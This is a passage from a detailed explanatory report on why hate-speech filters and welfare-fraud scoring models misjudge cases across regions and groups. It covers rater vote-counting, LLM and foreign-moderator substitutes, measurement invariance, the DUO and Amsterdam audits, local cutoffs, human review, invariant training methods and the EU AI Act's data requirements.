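### Turning five votes into a label

Suppose that two members of a targeted group and three other local people judge four posts. The numbers are votes for "harmful":

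| Post | Targeted group (2) | Others (3) | Majority rule | One vote is enough | Full spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | Harmless | Harmful | 1 of 5 |
| Q | 2 | 0 | Harmless | Harmful | 2 of 5, both from the group |
| R | 0 | 3 | Harmful | Harmful | 3 of 5, none from the group |
| S | 2 | 3 | Harmful | Harmful | 5 of 5 |

Under majority rule, the targeted group is outvoted on both posts where it disagrees with outsiders. Post Q might contain an insult that only the targeted group recognizes, and post R a reclaimed slur that only outsiders object to. The one-vote rule flags the insult in Q, but it also flags P because of one person who may have misread it.

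The rule also changes the system's score, even when the system flags the same items. A filter that flags R and S has a recall of 100% by majority vote and 50% if one vote is enough.

Choosing the five raters at random makes majority rule worse for small groups in the population. If only 10% of people recognize a word as an insult, a majority of the raters will recognize it less than 1% of the time. Recruiting raters separately from that 10% and reporting their votes separately solves this without letting one careless vote decide the result.

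Disputed posts are common. Muhumuza and colleagues examined HateXplain, a public dataset in which three people labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the three disagreed on 48.7% of 15,383 posts. In another part of the data, 42.6% of the disputes were only about whether a post was hateful or offensive. Carelessness doesn't explain these disputes well, because raters also marked the words they based their labels on. In 58% of the pairs that disagreed, at least half of the words marked by either rater were marked by both.

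A model trained on the majority labels matched the majority on 80% of undisputed posts and 58% of disputed ones. Training on the full spread of votes did not improve the match on disputed posts, but the comparison was unfair to that method because the researchers scored it against the majority label. The method did make the model somewhat less confident when it was wrong about disputed posts, which is useful if low-confidence cases go to a person. Muhumuza and colleagues also suggest replacing "hateful" and "offensive" with a scale of harm from 1 to 5.

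### Models and foreign moderators as substitutes

Local raters are scarce for many languages, so researchers have tried replacing them. To judge a substitute, they often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two judges for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each call 10% of posts hateful, they will agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreeing on 90% of posts therefore gives a kappa of only 0.44.

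In the Singapore study, *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, the best model, Phi-4, agreed with human labels on 211 comments with a kappa of about 0.42, although the abstract can be read as comparing the models with each other. These comments were deliberately difficult, since all of them had already been suspected of being hateful. On a more representative sample of 89 comments, Phi-4 reached a kappa of 0.91. A kappa is hard to interpret without knowing how the cases were chosen, so a local test should report easy and disputed cases separately.

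On the 89 comments, agreement was perfect for English but only 0.65 for Malay, though each language had few comments. The models read the Malay and Chinese comments in machine translation. A check of the resulting labels against the original languages gave a kappa of 0.56.

People from elsewhere can also help if they have enough background. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-C3MOD*, asked students from Indonesia and Germany to judge translated Korean comments. The students considered a call to "root out" pro-Japanese collaborators offensive because it sounded violent. Koreans widely condemn people who collaborated with Japanese colonial rule, and the Korean raters had not found the comment offensive. The researchers then had GPT-4o search the web and write neutral notes on such references. With the notes, the accuracy of three foreign raters rose from 22% to 61%. The test had only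 12 comments, and the raters were seeing them for the second time.

In the full system, three copies of GPT-4o judged 171 comments with the help of the notes. If all three gave the same answer, it was final. Otherwise, three foreign moderators voted. The system was right 78% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone, and the moderators had to read only 28 comments. They got 21 of those right, while each copy of GPT-4o got between 12 and 17.

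The rule for involving people was the weak point, because three copies of one model are likely to share a misunderstanding. The copies agreed on 143 comments and were wrong about 31 of them, so 31 of the system's 38 errors never reached a person. All three original Korean raters had agreed on the right answer for 14 of those 31. The foreign moderators had no chance to discover the problem, but one Korean checking a random sample of the unanimous verdicts could have.

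### Does a score mean the same thing in two groups?

Psychologists have a similar problem with questionnaires. A scale has *measurement invariance* if people with the same level of a quality get the same scores on average, whichever group they belong to. A common model of the answer to one question is

answer = intercept + loading × true level + chance

*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that a question's loading is how strongly the answer depends on the quality being measured, and its intercept is the expected answer of a person with an average level of that quality. Researchers check whether the same questions measure the same qualities in both groups (configural invariance), then whether the loadings are equal (metric), and then whether the intercepts are equal (scalar). Comparing the groups' averages is safe only if all three hold.

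A widely used depression questionnaire includes the statement "I had crying spells". In *The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale*, Carleton, Thibodeau and colleagues (2013) used data from about 4,600 people to compare the answers of men and women with the same total score, and concluded that this statement inflates women's scores. Crying is more acceptable for women in many places, so a woman may report more of it than an equally depressed man.

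A penalty that lowered all the Indian interview scores equally would be a difference in the intercept, while a weaker link between the scores and how well people work would be a difference in the loading.

Researchers comparing two groups need some questions that work the same way in both, so they can tell a difference in the scale from a difference between the groups. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) used four such *anchor items* to compare Black and white Americans. The loadings were generally similar, but the two groups had different thresholds for choosing a response, so a gap in their average scores could mislead. A local test set also needs anchors, such as "I will kill you tonight", which is a threat in both the North and the South. If the filter misses more of these in the South, it probably has trouble with the language there, which is a separate problem from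 the flowers.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, applied the idea to language models that detect hate speech. They took 421 HateCheck templates and changed only the group named, from women to Muslims, immigrants and four others. For each group g, they averaged this difference over the templates:

Δ(g) = error for group g − average error for the other six groups

All four models had at least 95% balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash did so 4.4 points more often. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the version about women but caught at least one other version. In 22 of these, it explained the sentence about women as personal dislike or an attack on an individual, but explained the same sentence about another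 group as an attack on that group. These explanations may not give the real cause of Hy4's verdicts, but the difference in verdicts doesn't depend on them. Giving the models a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

The models had seemed to over-flag harmless sentences about some groups, but most of the difference between groups disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical templates. That difference came from reclaimed slurs, which the test suite includes for only some groups. Similarly, a model can seem to serve a region badly if that region's part of the test is harder.

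Raters can also fail the invariance test. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) discusses people who choose between a model's answers so that developers can train it on those choices. One person may take "helpful" to mean "informative" while another does not. Asking each of them twice won't reveal the difference, because both can be consistent. The same could happen with "harmful" in the North and the South, particularly after translation, so the organization should ask some raters to explain their answers.

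### When the local majority is prejudiced

Where most people in a region despise a minority, most local raters may call an insult against it harmless, and a filter that passes the local test will leave the insult online. Asking members of the minority separately reveals the disagreement, but the organization still has to decide which answer to follow.

One reply is that describing a local meaning differs from adopting a local norm. Raters can report what a word refers to, what its user probably intended and how the people concerned take it, and the organization can apply its own rule to those answers. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that similarly separates description from judgment. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text targets a protected group, and a simple decision tree turns the answers into a verdict. This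 classifier was less accurate than a conventionally trained one on the dataset it learned from, but its accuracy fell less on other datasets.

But the tree also learns from labels, so it would reproduce a majority's prejudice if trained on that majority's verdicts. To keep the norm separate, an organization would have to write the last step itself. The result could also be stricter than people's own judgment, as in the experiment with dress codes and pets.

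The distinction is useful in the case of Edinson Cavani, a Uruguayan footballer in England who called a friend "negrito". According to Global Voices' *English soccer authorities suspend foreign star for a ‘racist’ remark* (2021), the word is a diminutive of "black" that Uruguayans use as an endearment, including for white people. England's Football Association accepted that Cavani had meant no offense, so the dispute was about its rule. The Buenos Aires Times' *Uruguayan players' union slams English FA for Cavani 'racism' ban* reports that the rule covered any reference to color or race, and the association fined him £100,000 and banned him for three matches for breaking it.

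Zwarte Piet ("Black Pete") is a harder case. He is the helper of Sinterklaas, the Dutch Saint Nicholas, and performers traditionally play him in black face paint and an Afro wig. According to the Oversight Board's *Depiction of Zwarte Piet*, a Dutch Facebook user posted a video in December 2020 of a child meeting Sinterklaas and two Piets, captioned "happy child!" Facebook removed it under a rule against blackface, and a majority of the Board upheld the removal.

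Dutch opinion leans the other way. Hart van Nederland's *Kanteling in pietendebat* (2026) reports a poll of 2,224 people in which 72% preferred the fully black Piet to one with smudges of soot, up from 64% a year earlier. Hart van Nederland's *Zwarte Piet nauwelijks meer te zien, maar naam blijft populair onder Nederlanders* (2026) describes another poll, in which only a third agreed with the changes to Piet's appearance. Suppose that 72% of Dutch raters would vote "harmless" on a video and the rest "harmful", although preferring a costume isn't the same as judging a video harmless. The label would then depend mostly on the counting rule, because a majority of five random raters would call the video harmless 86% of the time, while at least one would call it harmful 81% of the time.

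A fuller description partly avoids that. The Board accepted that many Dutch people enjoy the tradition "without apparent racist intent" and had no reason to doubt the user's sincerity. It also cited reports that Black children felt unsafe at home during the festival and were afraid to go to school. The person who reported the video was also in the Netherlands, so this wasn't simply a foreign company overruling a local custom.

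All of this still doesn't settle whether to remove the video. The Board's majority held that good intentions were not decisive, because many such posts together would create a degrading environment for Black people. The minority wanted better evidence that posts like this one caused that harm. It also objected that Facebook had provided too little information about its consultations in countries that celebrate Sinterklaas.

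The reply is therefore only partly right. It gives a good reason not to let a poll decide what Facebook allows, but choosing which questions to ask the raters already involves a norm. Raters will describe a happy child at a party if asked only what the user meant, but a racist caricature if asked only how Black children are affected. A test sheet should ask both questions, and the organization should then defend its rule as its own decision rather than attribute it to "local opinion".

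## Dropping the feature, fitting it locally or leaving the case to a person

Once an organization knows that a sign means something different in a new region, it has at least four options:

| Remedy | Works when | Needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature | Other features contain the useful information | Enough labels to know which feature to remove | Correlated features take its place |
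| Let its weight depend on the region | The organization knows which region a case belongs to | Labels from each region, or good information about it | Region can stand in for nationality or ethnicity |
| Set a local cutoff | The model still ranks local cases in roughly the right order | Local labels for a range of scores | Cannot repair a reversed sign |
| Send the case to a local reviewer | The reviewer can find out what the model can't | Reviewers, and a rule for choosing cases | The reviewer may make the same mistake |

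### Removing the feature

Removing a sign is a good response when the sign is useless everywhere. If it is useful in some region, removing it also takes it away from that region. In region A of the earlier example, the platform would no longer catch the 80 harmful posts that contain the phrase.

Removing a feature can also leave the mistaken inference in place. Take the harmless emoji that usually accompanied a harmful phrase in an earlier example. In a simple linear model,

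harm score = 3 × phrase + 0 × emoji + chance

phrase = 0.8 × emoji + chance

If developers delete the phrase and retrain the model, the emoji's weight rises from 0 to 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. In a region where the phrase is innocent, people who use the phrase may still add the emoji, and the retrained model will flag them for the emoji instead.

Something similar happened at DUO, the Dutch student finance agency. From 2012 to 2023 it looked for students who claimed the larger grant for living away from home but actually lived with their parents. Its scoring rule had only three inputs: type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, used a program to sort about 215,000 students from 2014 into three groups, without any data on their origins. They then estimated each group's origins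 from national statistics:

| Typical students in the group | Marked as high risk | Non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| At university, living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| In higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| In vocational education, living closer to their parents | 50% | 41% |

According to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024), migration background was never a criterion. But Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch descent to be labeled high-risk by the rule, because they tend to live closer to their parents after moving out. The government apologized and announced €61 million in compensation.

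Removing distance as well would not have solved the problem, because vocational education was also more common among these students. The audit measured whom the rule flagged but not who had cheated, so it can't show whether a short distance was a weaker sign of fraud in migrant families. That is plausible, though, if students from those families more often move out to a nearby address.

Amsterdam had a similar experience with a program for checking welfare applications. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, none of the program's 15 features referred to gender or ethnic background. In a trial without consequences for applicants, it still wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people of Western nationality.

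The city then changed the weights of its training examples, and the gap almost disappeared on the trial data. The city stated in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. But when the city used the model on real applications in the summer of 2023, the bias reversed, and the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants. The city abandoned the program that November.

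### Letting the weight depend on the region

A model can instead keep the feature and learn a separate weight for each region. In the earlier example, seeing the phrase should raise the log-odds of harm by 3.7 in region A and by 0.7 in region B, but lower them by 0.6 in region C. These numbers are the logarithms of the three likelihood ratios. A single weight for all three regions would be wrong in at least two of them.

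Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, prove a minimum size for this loss. Let γ be the smallest lead, in probability, that the best answer has over the second-best when the model knows the region. Let ε be the chance that two regions drawn at random for the same text call for different answers. The best model that ignores the region then makes more errors than the best one that uses it, by at least

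γ × ε / 2

If γ is 0.8 and ε is 0.05, ignoring the region lowers accuracy by at least 2 percentage points, however much data the developers have.

The team also compared ordinary training on pooled data with training that added information about the source of each case. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| | Pooled data | With added information |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence, according to a particular rater | 49.1 | 90.5 |
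| Stars a particular reviewer gave a product | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| Object in a picture, across artistic styles | 98.6 | 98.6 |

The pictures show no gain, as the theory predicts, because a dog has the same label in a photograph or a sketch. The jump for sentiment is surprisingly large, given that representing the rater added only 1.2 points in the five-country study of hate speech. A detailed profile may identify individual raters, which would help if some of the same people had labeled both the training and test sentences. The gain of 1.2 points for product reviews, where all the test reviewers were new to the model, is probably a better guide to what an organization can expect in an unfamiliar region.

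Fitting the weights to local labels is safer. *Prediction across healthcare settings*, a study of which emergency patients hospitals admit, found that models trained on a hospital's own data had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94, compared with 0.62 to 0.85 for models trained on another hospital's data. Some features, such as certain postal codes, were useful at only one hospital.

The problem with fitting a feature locally is that a person's region often reveals their nationality or ethnicity. A platform seldom knows which community a user belongs to, so it might guess from the user's name, language or contacts. Denmark's welfare agency could stop treating multigenerational homes as suspicious in communities where they are common, but it would first have to identify the families in those communities. Amnesty already objects to the agency's use of citizenship. Once a model has information about a family's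 community, it can also learn to treat that family more harshly because of other signs.

It is often better to use the circumstance that changes the sign's meaning. For a career gap, this could be the unemployment rate in the applicant's occupation, which was related to recruiters' penalties while the country was not. For a new address in Gaza, it could be whether the army had ordered people in that district to leave. Such facts can still correlate with ethnicity, but they give a reason for the different weight, which the person affected can check and dispute.

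### Setting a local cutoff

An organization can also keep the model and change only the score at which it flags a case, even if the vendor keeps the training data and the model's weights secret.

Whether this works depends on whether the sign has weakened or reversed. In this invented example, each region has 1,000 posts, 140 of them harmful, and the model gives each post a high, medium or low score:

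| | Training region | Weakened sign | Reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful among 100 high scores | 80 | 55 | 4 |
| Harmful among 100 medium scores | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| Harmful among 800 low scores | 20 | 65 | 128 |
| Precision if the platform flags medium and high scores | 60% | 38% | 6% |
| Precision if it flags only high scores | 80% | 55% | 4% |

Suppose the platform wants at least half of the flagged posts to be harmful. In the training region, it can flag posts with medium or high scores and catch 86% of the harmful ones. Where the sign has weakened, it can still meet the target by flagging only posts with high scores, but it then catches 39% of the harmful ones.

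Where the sign has reversed, a stricter cutoff lowers precision. Flagging every post would be more precise, at 14%. The AUROC in this region stays at 0.43 at any cutoff, because a cutoff doesn't change how the model ranks posts. Reversing the ranking would not meet the target either, since flagging only low-scoring posts would reach 16% precision.

A local cutoff also applies to the whole score, even if only one of many signs has weakened. Raising it to protect people who use a harmless phrase lets through threats that received a medium score for other reasons.

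Local cutoffs worked well in a medical study where the signs kept their direction. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, took models that screened emergency patients for COVID-19 at one group of British hospitals and applied them at other groups. At one of these, choosing a local cutoff raised average recall from 67% to 79%, and at another from 71% to 88%. The AUROC did not change, as expected, and retraining the models on local data raised it only slightly, for example from 0.869 to 0.889.

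In Amsterdam's pilot, the model flagged too many people. More than half of its training cases were labeled as worth investigating, whereas the city's staff normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports concluded that raising the cutoff could easily have fixed this. A higher cutoff would not have fixed the model's new bias against Dutch applicants, which Lighthouse Reports found harder to explain.

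### Sending the case to a local reviewer

A system can also *abstain*, passing the case to a person without giving a verdict. Many systems abstain when the model's confidence is low or when copies of it disagree, but neither rule catches confident mistakes, such as GPT-4o's 31 unanimous errors about Korean comments. A safer rule is to send a reviewer every case that depends on a sign whose meaning nobody has checked in the region the case comes from.

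Even good reviewers can't fully make up for a poor sign. Suppose they see the 178 flagged posts from region B, 7 of them harmful, and judge both harmful and harmless posts correctly 90% of the time. They will uphold about 6 correct accusations and 17 false ones. Review has cut the number of false accusations from 171 to 17, but nearly three-quarters of those that remain are false. If a sign is this weak, the platform should stop using it to choose cases for review.

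Reviewers also need rules that let them use what they know. At DUO, investigators decided which of the marked students to pursue. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), they treated living with a brother or an aunt as a potential risk, although the law entitled such students to the grant. *DUO CUB*, a summary of the audit findings, states that manual selection reinforced the bias of the process. Amsterdam's human process was also biased, but differently from the first model. Women were wrongly investigated more often than men, and people of non-Dutch nationality somewhat less often than Dutch people.

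An innocent family loses much less if a welfare office keeps paying until a reviewer has decided than if it stops the payment first. Review is least useful where reviewers have no time or no independent evidence, as with the officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked.

### Training on signs that are stable across regions

Some researchers hope to avoid local repairs by training a model to use only relationships that hold everywhere. For a set of features S, they look for

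P_r(Y | X_S) = the same in every training region r

The features to keep are usually causes of the outcome, because a cause may have the same effect in different places even if other signs change. The best-known method, *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), looks for a representation of the data for which the same classifier works best in every training region.

Dropping the feature works when a sign reverses and the developer knows which signs to trust. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulated objects whose shape determined their label. Color matched the label 98% of the time in training but only 2% in the test. An ordinary model's accuracy fell to 14%. A model restricted to shape stayed near 85%, but the researchers had chosen that feature for it.

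Results on real data are much less encouraging. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), compared models on 16 tasks, including predictions of income, unemployment and diabetes. In every task, a model that used all the features was more accurate in the new setting than one that used only the causal features. IRM usually performed no better than standard models trained on the causal features.

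Newer studies mostly agree. In the sentiment test by Zhu and colleagues, IRM reached 48.1%, slightly below the 49.1% for ordinary training. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary training frequently beats such methods on realistic tests, because the available regions are usually not enough to reveal which features are stable, and because the stable features may predict the outcome poorly in a particular place. According to *Rural Readiness* (2026), Teterwak and colleagues also found in 2025 that carefully tuned ordinary training was highly competitive.

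But ordinary training may do well partly because the tests are easy. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most leading benchmarks lack the kind of shift that would lower a model's score for relying on unstable signs. Good averages can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found groups of cases in which such signs make a model less accurate.

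On three image tests designed to contain misleading signs, the method in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) beat ordinary training by 38.9, 49.5 and 6.6 percentage points. It used a few unlabeled cases from the new setting, so it still needed some local data. Some of the other specialized methods did worse than ordinary training on the same tests.

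Better general-purpose models have not removed the problem either. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine recent models for data in tables, and all of them did worse when the data distribution shifted.

Even a perfect stability method would discard some useful signs. In the earlier example, owning a motorbike had a likelihood ratio of 6 as a sign of wealth in an Indian village and 1 in Mumbai. Because the ratio differs, the method would drop motorbikes in both places. That does no harm in Mumbai, but an aid program in the village would lose one of its best signs of wealth, since 86% of motorbike owners there are better off, compared with half of all households. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) therefore proposes keeping unstable features and changing how the model uses them in each new place.

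A few local labels can help developers decide which signs to keep. Kostin's team describes a skin cancer model for two populations with different skin tones. The causes of the disease are a stable basis for prediction, one symptom differs between the populations, and another may or may not. Developers can train one model without the doubtful symptom and another with it, then compare them on labelled local patients. For linear models, the number of labels they need is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two models' errors. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can reliably exploit the better model with far fewer labels. If the two models perform almost equally well, telling them apart takes many labels, but choosing the wrong one does little harm.

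### What EU law requires

European discrimination law limits these choices, even for a simple rule like DUO's. Holstege and colleagues explain that a neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The EU's top court applied this to a Spanish pension rule that disadvantaged part-time workers, more than 80% of whom were women. An agency that wants to keep a disputed sign therefore needs evidence that the sign works for the people it affects. Openly weighting a sign differently by ethnicity would usually be direct discrimination, which is harder to justify.

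The EU's AI Act requires training, validation and testing data to account for where a system will be used. Under the current text of Article 10(4), published in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data must take into account characteristics "particular to the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of the intended use, but only as far as the system's purpose requires.

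The duty applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. These include many systems for employment, education, migration and access to essential services, so it should cover interview scoring and many welfare checks. Ordinary content moderation is not on the list, and the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that the law firm Cooley dates to July 27, 2026, postponed them just before the first were due to begin. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed fields and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products.

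Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122* reproduces a passage under which a high-risk system trained and tested on data reflecting its intended setting should be presumed to meet the relevant data requirement. This gives developers a legal reason to collect local data, but local data can still have the wrong labels. Meta's reviewers labeled real Arabic posts containing "shaheed" under a rule based on the English word "martyr".

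Article 10(2) is closer to that problem. It requires developers of high-risk systems to state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", to examine possible biases, and to identify gaps in the data. For example, a company that scores interviews would have to state that it treats a concise story as a sign of competence, and an Indian recruiter could then test that claim.
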